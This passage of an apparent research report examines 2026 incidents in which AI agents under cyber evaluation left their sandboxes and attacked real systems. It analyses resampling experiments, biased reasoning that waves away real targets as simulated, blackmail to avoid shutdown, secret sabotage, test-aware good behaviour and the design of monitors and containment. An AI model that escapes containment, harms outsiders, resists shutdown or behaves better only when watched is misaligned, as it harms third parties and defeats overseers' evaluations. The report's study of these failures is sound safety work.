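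| Provider safeguards | Cyber classifiers absent | Absent | Absent | Reduced |
| Scope instruction | Partial: listed targets but not how agents could use the internet | No limits; prompts wrongly said there was no internet | Generic instructions, less detailed than in products | Unknown as of 7 August |
| Containment | Partial: separate machines, but internet open on purpose | Assumed, but internet open by mistake | Present and tested, but agents got around it | Assumed, but internet open by mistake |
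| Live monitoring | Absent; general security monitoring raised an alert after three days | Absent | Security alerts present; reasoning monitors absent | Unknown as of 7 August |
| Human review | Began after the alert | Samples only; full search began in July | Staff investigated alerts but let tests continue or restart | Unknown as of 7 August |

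## Tests of whether trained-in values hold

Experiments run after July 2026 give a better idea than testers had then of how well their models' values would hold up. The most detailed are in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which studied three of the company's own incidents in depth. A single transcript can't show why a model attacked or whether it would do so again, so Anthropic reran parts of the transcripts with changes and built simulated versions of the incidents.

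### Rerunning a transcript with different evidence

Resampling starts from the record of everything a model read, wrote and did. Researchers cut the record off just before an important decision, change something in it, and have the same model continue from there many times. If the model attacks as often with the change as without it, whatever they changed probably wasn't causing the attack. To follow the model for several steps, they use a second model to simulate the replies to its commands, so no real system is at risk.

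Anthropic reran the episode in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Just before the point where the model had committed to that plan, the researchers added signs that its internet connection was real, such as genuine certificate details. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%.

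The researchers inserted a blunter statement, of a kind rarely found on real servers, that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. With that line in place, Mythos 5 never went ahead by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

Reminders of the rules wore off quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it read was a message limiting it to the systems named in its task. The rate fell to 55% if it had taken one more step since the message, and to 40% after three more steps. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. A rule in the original prompt might still help, even over a thousand steps, by keeping the model from starting on the plan at all.

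Opus 4.7 already knew that the company it attacked was real, and a record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. The model engaged the company's systems in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of that was only reading. A forceful note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 answered yes 75% of the time when the researchers asked whether it had authorisation. But when they asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted, so it had the relevant value but hadn't applied it.

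The internal research model stopped after recognising a real company, but in reruns from that moment it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

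The same model gave up readily when the researchers changed its instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. Starting from the point where its target disappeared, it abandoned the task within four turns every time. But starting from a later point, after it had begun debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

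All these reruns start after something has already gone wrong, so some of the model's misbehaviour may simply continue what came before. The reruns are better evidence of what changes a model's behaviour than of how often it misbehaves.

### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Opus 4.7 mainly showed recklessness, one of the two faults in Anthropic's September diagnosis. It accepted that its target was real and attacked without checking whether it was allowed to. Mythos 5 was also reckless, and its reading of the evidence was biased towards continuing.

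The experiment with separate copies of Mythos 5 measured this bias. The copies saw one result at a time and judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest.

That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while nobody had asked the original. The internal research model offers a fairer test because it had stopped to investigate whether the internet was real. It still interpreted only 31% of the evidence as signs of reality, compared with 66% for a fresh copy.

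The bias grew during the Mythos 5 run. Researchers paused the transcript at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. As many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might shortly after it had chosen its plan. The share fell to around 15% about 180 actions later and was close to zero when the model published the package. Acknowledgement rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read.

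In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%. Across cases where the model had admitted some possibility of harm and faced the same challenge, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time. These results don't prove that the model was lying.

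### Good values and a bad reading of the situation

In conversation, the questioner usually tells the model who hasn't consented. Someone who asks "Would you break into a company that hadn't agreed to it?" has already stated the only fact that is hard to establish. During a long task, the model has to notice that consent is in question, collect evidence and decide whether the company agreed, and it can finish the task only if it decides that the company did.

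The researchers asked the internal research model 300 times whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real, and 225 times it indicated that it would not. In 210 of those cases it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in other models. When they reran the attack on the software developer, six of seven models frequently continued the attack under conditions in which they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the inconsistency was clear in just three models. The researchers suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

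*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the training meant to make them harmless consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. This had worked for models that people mostly chatted with, but it left gaps once models began using tools to act.

Training may also teach a model to expect simulations, because many training environments are simulations. Anthropic found that in about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by claiming its surroundings weren't real. In one, it used a colleague's credit card without clear permission, reasoning correctly that it was in a sandbox "anyway". A model that has usually been right about this may make the same assumption on the real internet, although Anthropic could not identify a single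 root cause for the bias.

### Replaying the incidents in simulation

Anthropic also ran complete exercises from the beginning. A language model acting as an automated auditor created the setting, played the outside systems and people, and adapted to what the tested model did. One group of exercises imitated the incidents with capture-the-flag tasks whose only solution was outside the permitted scope. Another used ordinary programming tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

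Järviniemi and colleagues built their own set of 100 simulated hacking scenarios and counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table combines their results with Anthropic's.

| Model | Severely harmful act in Anthropic's capture-the-flag test | Attempt to leave the sandbox in Anthropic's programming test | Attempt to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
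| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | – |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

The capture-the-flag figures come from 150 runs. Severely harmful acts included faking an identity, planting a malicious file, deceiving a person and breaking into someone else's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82% of runs, far more than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. But those two newer models did no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the test shows that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, not that models are steadily improving.

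The sandbox test gives more support to a trend, with the rate of attempts to leave the sandbox falling to 15% for Opus 5 and to zero for Mythos 5.1. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst.

In a third scenario, Anthropic reproduced a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic made the exploits easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of the eight production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained in environments that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs. This result is one reason Anthropic suspects such environments are the main cause of the differences between its models.

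These percentages are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce, because the auditor actively looks for ways to make the model misbehave. Nobody knows how often a model in ordinary use is given an impossible task with unclear permissions. If one job in 1,000 were like that, a model that does serious harm in a third of such jobs would do it in about one job in 3,000.

Another difficulty is that a model is correct when it calls these settings simulated, and an agent that deceives someone it knows is imaginary has not obviously done anything wrong. Every time Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in the capture-the-flag test, it treated at least part of the situation as fake. In 76% of those runs it seemed to treat the whole environment as fake, and in the others it accepted that the infrastructure was real but called the people bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully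 only when they had stated that the environment was simulated.

Mythos 5 used the same reasoning on the real internet, which weakens that defence. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's output identifies the setting as a simulation. This seems right for cyber tests, since an agent in a practice network with a route to the internet can reach both simulated and real systems.

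The last column of the table shows how much a rate depends on the test. Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in a third of Anthropic's runs and tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of AISI's. The two tests counted different acts in different scenarios, so the rates don't contradict each other, but a tester couldn't use either as the model's general failure rate. Two models from another developer also tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra in 32% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%.

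Even a single model can vary this much between situations. Anthropic put each of its models into transcripts from three incidents, just before a harmful step, and sampled one turn. Opus 5 held back every time in the Mythos 5 transcript, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 transcript, and almost never in the internal research model's. Sampling one turn in the middle of another model's work is an artificial test, but anyone who decided how far to trust Opus 5 from one of these transcripts would have been badly wrong about at least one of the others.

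### Does alignment training carry over?

The best evidence that trained-in values can hold comes from Kutasov and colleagues. They tested whether a model would use unethical means to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model refusing to do so in very similar situations, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained the model's reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%.

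The same improvement then came from one twenty-eighth as much data of a quite different kind, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The model had no tools and faced no temptation itself in these examples, so it must have carried something over from advising people to acting on its own. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how its models should behave, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

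*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that documents like these can also change what a model learns later. Two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different descriptions of their intended character.

Training directly on situations like those in a test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. An outside evaluator who sees a perfect score on a well-known test therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model on similar situations.

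These results come from short, fictional dilemmas and mostly smaller models. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. They also write that Anthropic had applied the methods to every production model since Opus 4.5. Mythos 5 had therefore presumably been trained with them before it attacked strangers.

Newer models seem to reason with less bias. Anthropic ran 12 scenarios five times each and had a model grade the bias from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6, compared with about 4 for Mythos 5 and between 4.5 and 5.9 for most earlier models. Anthropic had not been tracking this bias while training the newer models, so it counts the improvement as a case of better training carrying over to something it hadn't targeted.

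The scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Anthropic chose scenarios that brought out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other models, so any model not used in the selection could score misleadingly well. A low score also doesn't guarantee good conduct. Opus 4.6 had one of the worst bias scores but did severe harm in only 21% of the capture-the-flag runs, a quarter of Mythos 5's rate.

Anthropic made something closer to a controlled comparison before releasing Mythos 5. In some early training tasks, a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and Anthropic rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much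 more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy.

Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a midpoint checkpoint with a wider range of alignment tasks. The resulting model averaged 2.8 on the bias scale, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Alignment training evidently helps with this fault when it includes the right kind of situation.

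Mythos 5 therefore belonged to AISI's category of "models with alignment training", but it had not been trained to give up on an impossible task. Some agents in AISI's exercise badly needed that training. AISI could hardly have learned of this gap from Anthropic's evaluations, in which the two versions looked nearly the same.

Researchers are divided, or at least cautious, about how far such training generalises. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an overall judgement, not a measurement, but it is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that their most obvious method generalised poorly. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining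 generalize?* is less encouraging. It reports that the benefits of training on documents about well-behaved AIs did not carry over to realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour.

The most practical reason for doubt is that Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its scope. The audits may have been accurate about the situations they covered. Training can evidently carry over to situations that developers did not train on, but so far neither developers nor testers can reliably predict which ones.

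### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test makes it look safer than it is. Believing that its surroundings are simulated can make a model look less safe than it is, because harmful acts then seem harmless, as with Mythos 5. A model can hold both beliefs in the same run, which makes the result hard to correct in either direction.

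In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the speaker said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment. The model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested, so the score did not show that Anthropic had solved the problem.

Tests can miss a small amount of real misbehaviour this way. Suppose a model breaks its limits in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 95% of tests, it will break its limits in only 1% of them, and a run of 50 tests would have about a 60% chance of showing no violations.

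Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer Anthropic models attacked much less often but also suspected a test much more often. The main uncertainty about this result is its cause, as the researchers say they cannot tell how much of the improvement is better alignment and how much is better recognition of tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, but it identified the purpose of the exercise 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards.

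The main evidence of whether the models suspected a test was what they wrote, but a model can suspect something without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2, a later model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so when a model doesn't mention a test, that is becoming weaker evidence that it was unaware of one. Automated monitors also make mistakes, so a run they didn't flag may still contain misbehaviour.

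Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had models work in a fictional AI laboratory on an experiment they had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 runs, it wrote that the situation might be a test. It sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight. These numbers are too small to show whether suspecting a test made sabotage more or less likely.

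Ten of the other models committed no secret sabotage in 200 runs, 20 per model. That is reassuring about the group, but with so few runs each, any one model's true rate could still be as high as about 16%. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they searched deliberately for failures and adjusted the scenario to a few of the models. The others might fail in a version that nobody has tried.

AISI's earlier case study, which found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models, is stronger evidence than Sonnet 4.5's perfect score. The institute designed its simulated coding work to look like real use, and none of the models could reliably distinguish the transcripts from real ones. Still, two of them could tell tests from real use when prompted to consider it, and the scenarios covered only one kind of job. A model's restraint while editing a laboratory's code is weak evidence of what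 it will do 20 hours into a hacking exercise it cannot solve.

In early 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of the model's misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, since the model's awareness of being evaluated might have made the assessment less sensitive. METR had also noticed some mild misbehaviour that the assessment missed, and suspected there was more.

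METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Public use avoids the artificiality of tests, but its record includes only incidents that somebody notices. When METR wrote its review, Anthropic had not yet discovered the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. The break-in was far from catastrophic and involved a version that Anthropic never released, so it doesn't refute METR's conclusion, but it does confirm the suspicion that the assessment had missed things.

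## Setting reliance and constraints for an agent evaluation

An evaluator who cannot predict how an agent will behave in a new exercise still has to decide how much containment to build. An evaluator who expects the agent to stay within bounds will see less reason to add a barrier. Putting numbers on that expectation lets the evaluator work out how well the agent would have to behave, and how much evidence would be needed, to justify leaving the barrier out.

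### When a safeguard is worth its cost

A safeguard is worth paying for if, on average, it prevents more loss than it costs:

N × p × L × r > C

Here N is the number of runs, p is the chance that an agent commits an out-of-scope act in a run, and L is the average loss from such an act. The safeguard would prevent a share r of that loss, at a cost C that includes staff time and delay.

Suppose a tester plans 122 runs, as many as AISI ran in July. The other figures are invented. An out-of-scope act does £500,000 of harm on average, and a monitored gateway that lets agents reach only a few approved sites would prevent 90% of that harm for £20,000. The gateway pays for itself if p is above

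20,000 / (122 × 500,000 × 0.9) ≈ 0.036%

or about one run in 2,700. A tester who leaves it out to save money is in effect betting that the agent goes out of bounds less often than that.

Cheap safeguards are worth adding even when a bad run is very unlikely. For example, a line in the prompt that costs £50 of someone's time and prevents only half the harm breaks even if one run in 610,000 goes badly.

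The number of runs can matter as much as the agent's behaviour. Irregular says incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, the gateway would prevent about £5,500 of harm across 122 runs and would not be worth buying. But Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, and across 5,000 runs the gateway would prevent £225,000 of harm.

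L is the hardest figure to estimate. Most of the harm falls on strangers while the tester pays for the safeguard, so testers who count only their own losses will spend too little. L is also an average, which can obscure a rare disaster. If one act in a hundred does £50 million of harm, that alone adds £500,000 to L, and many people would want more protection against such an act than the average would justify. Testers can at least try several values of L. At £50,000, the break-even rate in the example rises to 0.36%, still far lower than a few dozen clean runs can establish.

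A second safeguard can prevent only the harm that gets past the first. If p is 1%, the expected harm in the example is £610,000, and the gateway reduces it to £61,000. A monitor that stopped 90% of the remainder would save about £55,000 more, but it would save much less if it tended to fail in the same runs as the gateway.

### How many clean runs would be enough?

A tester might defend an open network by citing a record without incidents. The rule of three is a quick way to judge such a record. If an agent goes out of bounds with probability p in each independent run, the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n clean runs, 3/n is therefore an approximate 95% upper bound on p.

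The tester in the example would need about 8,200 clean runs of the same model under the same conditions to bring the bound below the break-even rate. That is 67 exercises of 122 runs each. If the agents were on the real internet, collecting this evidence could do more harm than the gateway's £20,000 cost. An agent that went out of bounds exactly at the break-even rate would do so about three times in 8,200 runs, causing £1.5 million of harm.

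A less cautious tester could use a best guess instead of an upper bound. If every possible rate is treated as equally likely before testing, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next run will be bad after n clean ones. The tester would still need about 2,700 clean runs.

In AISI's test, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs, about 570 times the break-even rate, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, nearly 80 times that rate. The other five models stayed in bounds in all 44 of their runs, but by the rule of three, their rate could still be as high as 6.8%. That figure assumes that all five have the same rate. For a single model with nine clean runs, the exact upper bound is 28%.

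Runs that influence one another provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. In July, later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in a batch and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With batches of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, 8,200 clean runs provide as much evidence as about 780 independent ones, so the upper bound rises to ten times the break-even rate. Harm from linked runs also comes all at once, as when about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack.

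The old count becomes unreliable when the model is new, the task is harder or the run is longer. Using the overall July rate of 8% to predict each model's behaviour would have been badly wrong for Mythos 5, and possibly wrong in the opposite direction for the other models. It therefore makes sense for testers to record which model and conditions their estimate of p applies to, and to stop using the estimate when either changes.

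Testers can estimate p more safely by blocking the agent's access to outside systems and logging its attempts to reach them, because blocked attempts harm nobody. The number of attempts is an imperfect guide, since an agent that finds one route closed may give up or look harder for another. But 20 attempts in 100 runs would show that the agent's values can't replace the barrier.

### The practices that evaluators adopted

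After the summer's incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, and it adopted them itself. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA made many similar recommendations in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), in which "super intelligence" refers to AI systems. The table compares six of the practices with remedies from the experiments on operators and drivers.

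| Practice | Closest tested remedy |
|---|---|
| No internet by default | None; the case for restricting where a car's automation works rests on argument |
| Isolation checked before each run | Partial: experiencing planted failures helped students notice later ones |
| Tasks confirmed solvable | None |
| Boundaries phrased as instructions | None for people; reruns with models support explicit prohibitions |
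| Live monitoring | Partial: occasional manual work, and perhaps knowing when automation tends to fail, improved people's monitoring |
| A stopping rule | None |

Most of these practices have no match in the experiments because the experiments looked for ways to make people monitor better, whereas the practices mainly try to make safety depend less on people's attention. The lack of a match is no reason to reject them. A firewall works without constant human attention, although the person who configures it can still make a mistake.

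**Network access.** Under Anthropic's rules, the sandbox should be able to connect only to the interface through which the model runs, and the access keys for that interface should stay outside the sandbox. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of permitted addresses and a monitored gateway for any necessary traffic. Irregular has cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests until it has a new way of containing them, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted by Semafor.

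Anthropic wants testers to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying its configuration and then by trying to escape. The model must stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise closely, with the internet disconnected and ideally a second sandbox around the first.

A model's failure to escape is limited evidence that the environment is secure, since the model may have missed a flaw it would find in a longer run. A simple automatic check can also help, in which the software tries to contact an outside address before the agent starts and cancels the run if it gets an answer. This would probably have exposed the open connection in Irregular's exercises, but not the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited. A written reminder to check would be a poor substitute, since an on-screen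 "Verify" had no effect on Skitka's students.

Testers could also borrow from Bahner's experiment by occasionally opening a route to a harmless dummy server without telling the staff on duty. If nobody reports the route, the team learns that its checks missed it, without endangering an outsider.

**Solvable tasks.** Impossible tasks probably contributed to several of the incidents, so a tester who knows the intended solution should run it as a script before each batch. The script should also run during the exercise, because a target can crash halfway through, as in the invented password file example. If nobody has solved the problem before, the prompt can give the agent permission to stop. This worked well with Anthropic's internal research model early in a run.

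Anthropic's practices call for every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network use, and to phrase the limits as instructions. False claims about network access have caused problems outside Anthropic's own tests. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular had also told its models they had no internet access, and that one of them exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

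A specific prohibition prevented most of the attacks in AISI's reruns, but reminders soon lost their effect in Anthropic's. Testers therefore have good reason both to write the rules down and to enforce them by other means.

Anthropic wants a live monitor that is given the scope of the exercise and reads the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. Its new classifier blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Bainbridge thought this kind of fast automatic response was necessary when a process can fail within seconds.

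Network traffic is especially useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's account of what it is doing. The model may persuade a monitor that a server is simulated, but that doesn't change whether the server's address is on the permitted list.

People still have to review the alerts and look for what the monitor missed. Laboratory results suggest giving reviewers some complete transcripts to read by hand and telling them where trouble is most likely. Irregular's incidents usually occurred late in a simulation, so a reviewer with limited time might start with the last part of long runs in which the agent was failing.

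**Stopping and restarting.** NIST, NSA and CISA recommend deciding in advance how to respond to defined scenarios and automating the response. They also recommend rating incidents by severity and strengthening containment before agents resume work. If a rule had ended any run in which an agent scanned the internal network, OpenAI's on-call staff would not have had to make the decision of 27 June. The rule should also specify who can approve a restart and what evidence they need, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet again a day after its evaluations resumed in July.

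### Objections to tighter containment

Irregular rightly objects that closing the network makes a test less realistic. Testers can recover much of the realism by copying common tools to a local server and adding simulated websites and employees to the range. The local server then needs its own protection, as OpenAI discovered with its package server. A sealed range also can't reproduce the variety of the real internet, so it is a poor way to measure how well an agent finds unexpected resources online. For tests that need a connection, Anthropic will work with evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt out-of-scope actions.

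A sealed test may also understate what a model can do. Testers could measure the gap by running some agents in a sealed range and others with monitored outside access. But by the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 20% one takes about 200 runs of each kind, and the connected runs carry the risk the testers are trying to avoid. If they can't justify those runs, they can report the sealed score as a lower bound and choose safeguards with a margin for greater capability.

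Checks also take time, which is scarce when an evaluation has to finish within two or three days. But building controls is largely one-off work, and automatic checks add little delay to each later run. Developers can also allow more time, since they control when a model is released. If a model is already in use, slower testing may leave its dangers unmeasured for longer, and C should include that risk.

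False alarms are harder to deal with. Irregular points out that existing monitoring tools flag most of the attacks that a hacking test is supposed to include. Reviewers who see many false alarms for each real one may learn to dismiss every alarm. A monitor that flags forbidden destinations should do better than one that flags suspicious behaviour, since an attack on a permitted machine is harmless.

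If the system stops flagged runs automatically, testers can repeat them, so each false alarm wastes a run and some time. But the monitor may stop the most aggressive and capable agents most often. Repeating only those runs until they finish without being flagged would bias the results, so testers should report how many runs they stopped and how far the agents had got.

The last objection is that a better sandbox will make people complacent about it. This risk is serious because a long record of successful containment creates the same false comfort as a long record of good behaviour. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before agents escaped from it. NIST, NSA and CISA advise designing controls with the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. This means keeping prompt rules and monitoring even when the network is supposedly sealed, and planting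 faults to see whether anyone notices.

Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of the AI testing firm Gray Swan, told Semafor that one could follow every best practice and still suspect that new ones were needed. Any list of practices drawn up after last summer's failures could also need additions, since the next agents evaluated under it will be more capable.

### Should the model's values count?

In its response, AISI holds that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic accepts the need for containment but also counts its incidents as alignment failures, even though an open network made them possible. On that view, a model should behave well when other safeguards fail.

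The two positions are compatible because they apply to different people's work. A developer should try to make p as low as possible. An evaluator should choose barriers assuming p is no lower than the evidence shows, which for a new model usually means assuming it could be quite high. Confusion arises when an evaluator assumes the developer has already succeeded.

Good values also matter when a model works outside a sandbox. AISI investigated Mythos 5's alignment partly because people increasingly give models long, unsupervised tasks. A company that lets an agent manage its email can't cut the agent off from everyone outside the company, so it relies on the model's judgement far more than a cyber tester needs to.

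An evaluator can study the agent's judgement without relying on it by keeping the real network closed and letting the agent find a simulated route that looks open.

### Tracking and investigating incidents

Better estimates of p require records of what went wrong, including cases that caused no harm. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near miss as an event that caused no control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An agent that repeatedly tries a blocked address might qualify. If evaluators shared near misses, as airlines do, they could discover a model's tendencies before any single evaluator had thousands of runs.

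On 28 July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents of agent misbehaviour and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR had already documented 44 incidents in a May report, using models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It rates each incident in its catalogue on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and what the agent did to avoid detection (METR, 2026).

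In the investigations METR proposes, investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would then look for causes in training, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes. This would require running the models, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. In the most thorough version, they would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

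Lack of access is a practical obstacle. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research prototype that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so they could not rerun its decisions as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) makes a related case for giving investigators more information. Voluntary incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning, which could help explain its actions. The paper groups possible causes into features of the system, the context it worked in, and errors in its thinking, such as misunderstanding a request. It recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools for investigators.

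Staff interviews and documents written before the incident may be more valuable to an inquiry into overtrust than the agent's reasoning. A tester who writes down p, its source and the safeguards that depend on it will leave investigators the record they need.

Irregular's account of its own incidents shows why an outside investigation can help. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, computer scientist Alan Woodward argues that the company gave three incompatible explanations for the name clash between its fictional target and a real website. The explanations were that staff had overlooked the website, that they could not reasonably have found it, and that they had chosen the name before the website existed. Irregular plans to check names again before each run, which would directly address only the last of these. Repeated checks might also help staff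 catch a website they had overlooked, but Woodward is right that the choice of remedy depends on the cause.

Woodward also objected that the fixes had no dates, no named people responsible for them, and no criteria that outsiders could use to verify them. The Record contrasted this with AISI's technical report, which gave the number of incidents and when staff detected them. Irregular may have had less freedom to publish because it worked for several competing developers, but customer confidentiality doesn't prevent a company from saying who will fix a problem and by when.

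### Shared standards by December 2026

Governments had issued guidance by the end of the year, but evaluators could choose whether to follow it. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the October document from NIST, NSA and CISA as voluntary and as the US government's most detailed guidance on securing AI test sandboxes. The agencies also recommend notifying the government of incidents, coordinating with the people affected and publishing information. In November, Australia published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers tests where agents have tools, credentials or network access, or where testers have reduced a model's safeguards.

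In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out plans to work with the industry on practices that could later inform formal standards. The institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

Standards for responding to incidents are at an earlier stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. Remaining work includes updating NIST's incident response guidelines, collecting better evidence, and clarifying who is responsible when one organisation develops a model and another deploys it. The Irregular incidents raised the same problem between a developer and its tester.

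The industry's own standards are also unfinished. Irregular plans a white paper on conducting cyber evaluations securely. OpenAI said in August that it would take part and would bring national institutes, evaluators and other laboratories together to agree on shared practices. Until they agree, a developer's conditions for access may have more force than government guidance, because an evaluator can ignore a voluntary recommendation but can't test an unreleased model that the developer withholds.
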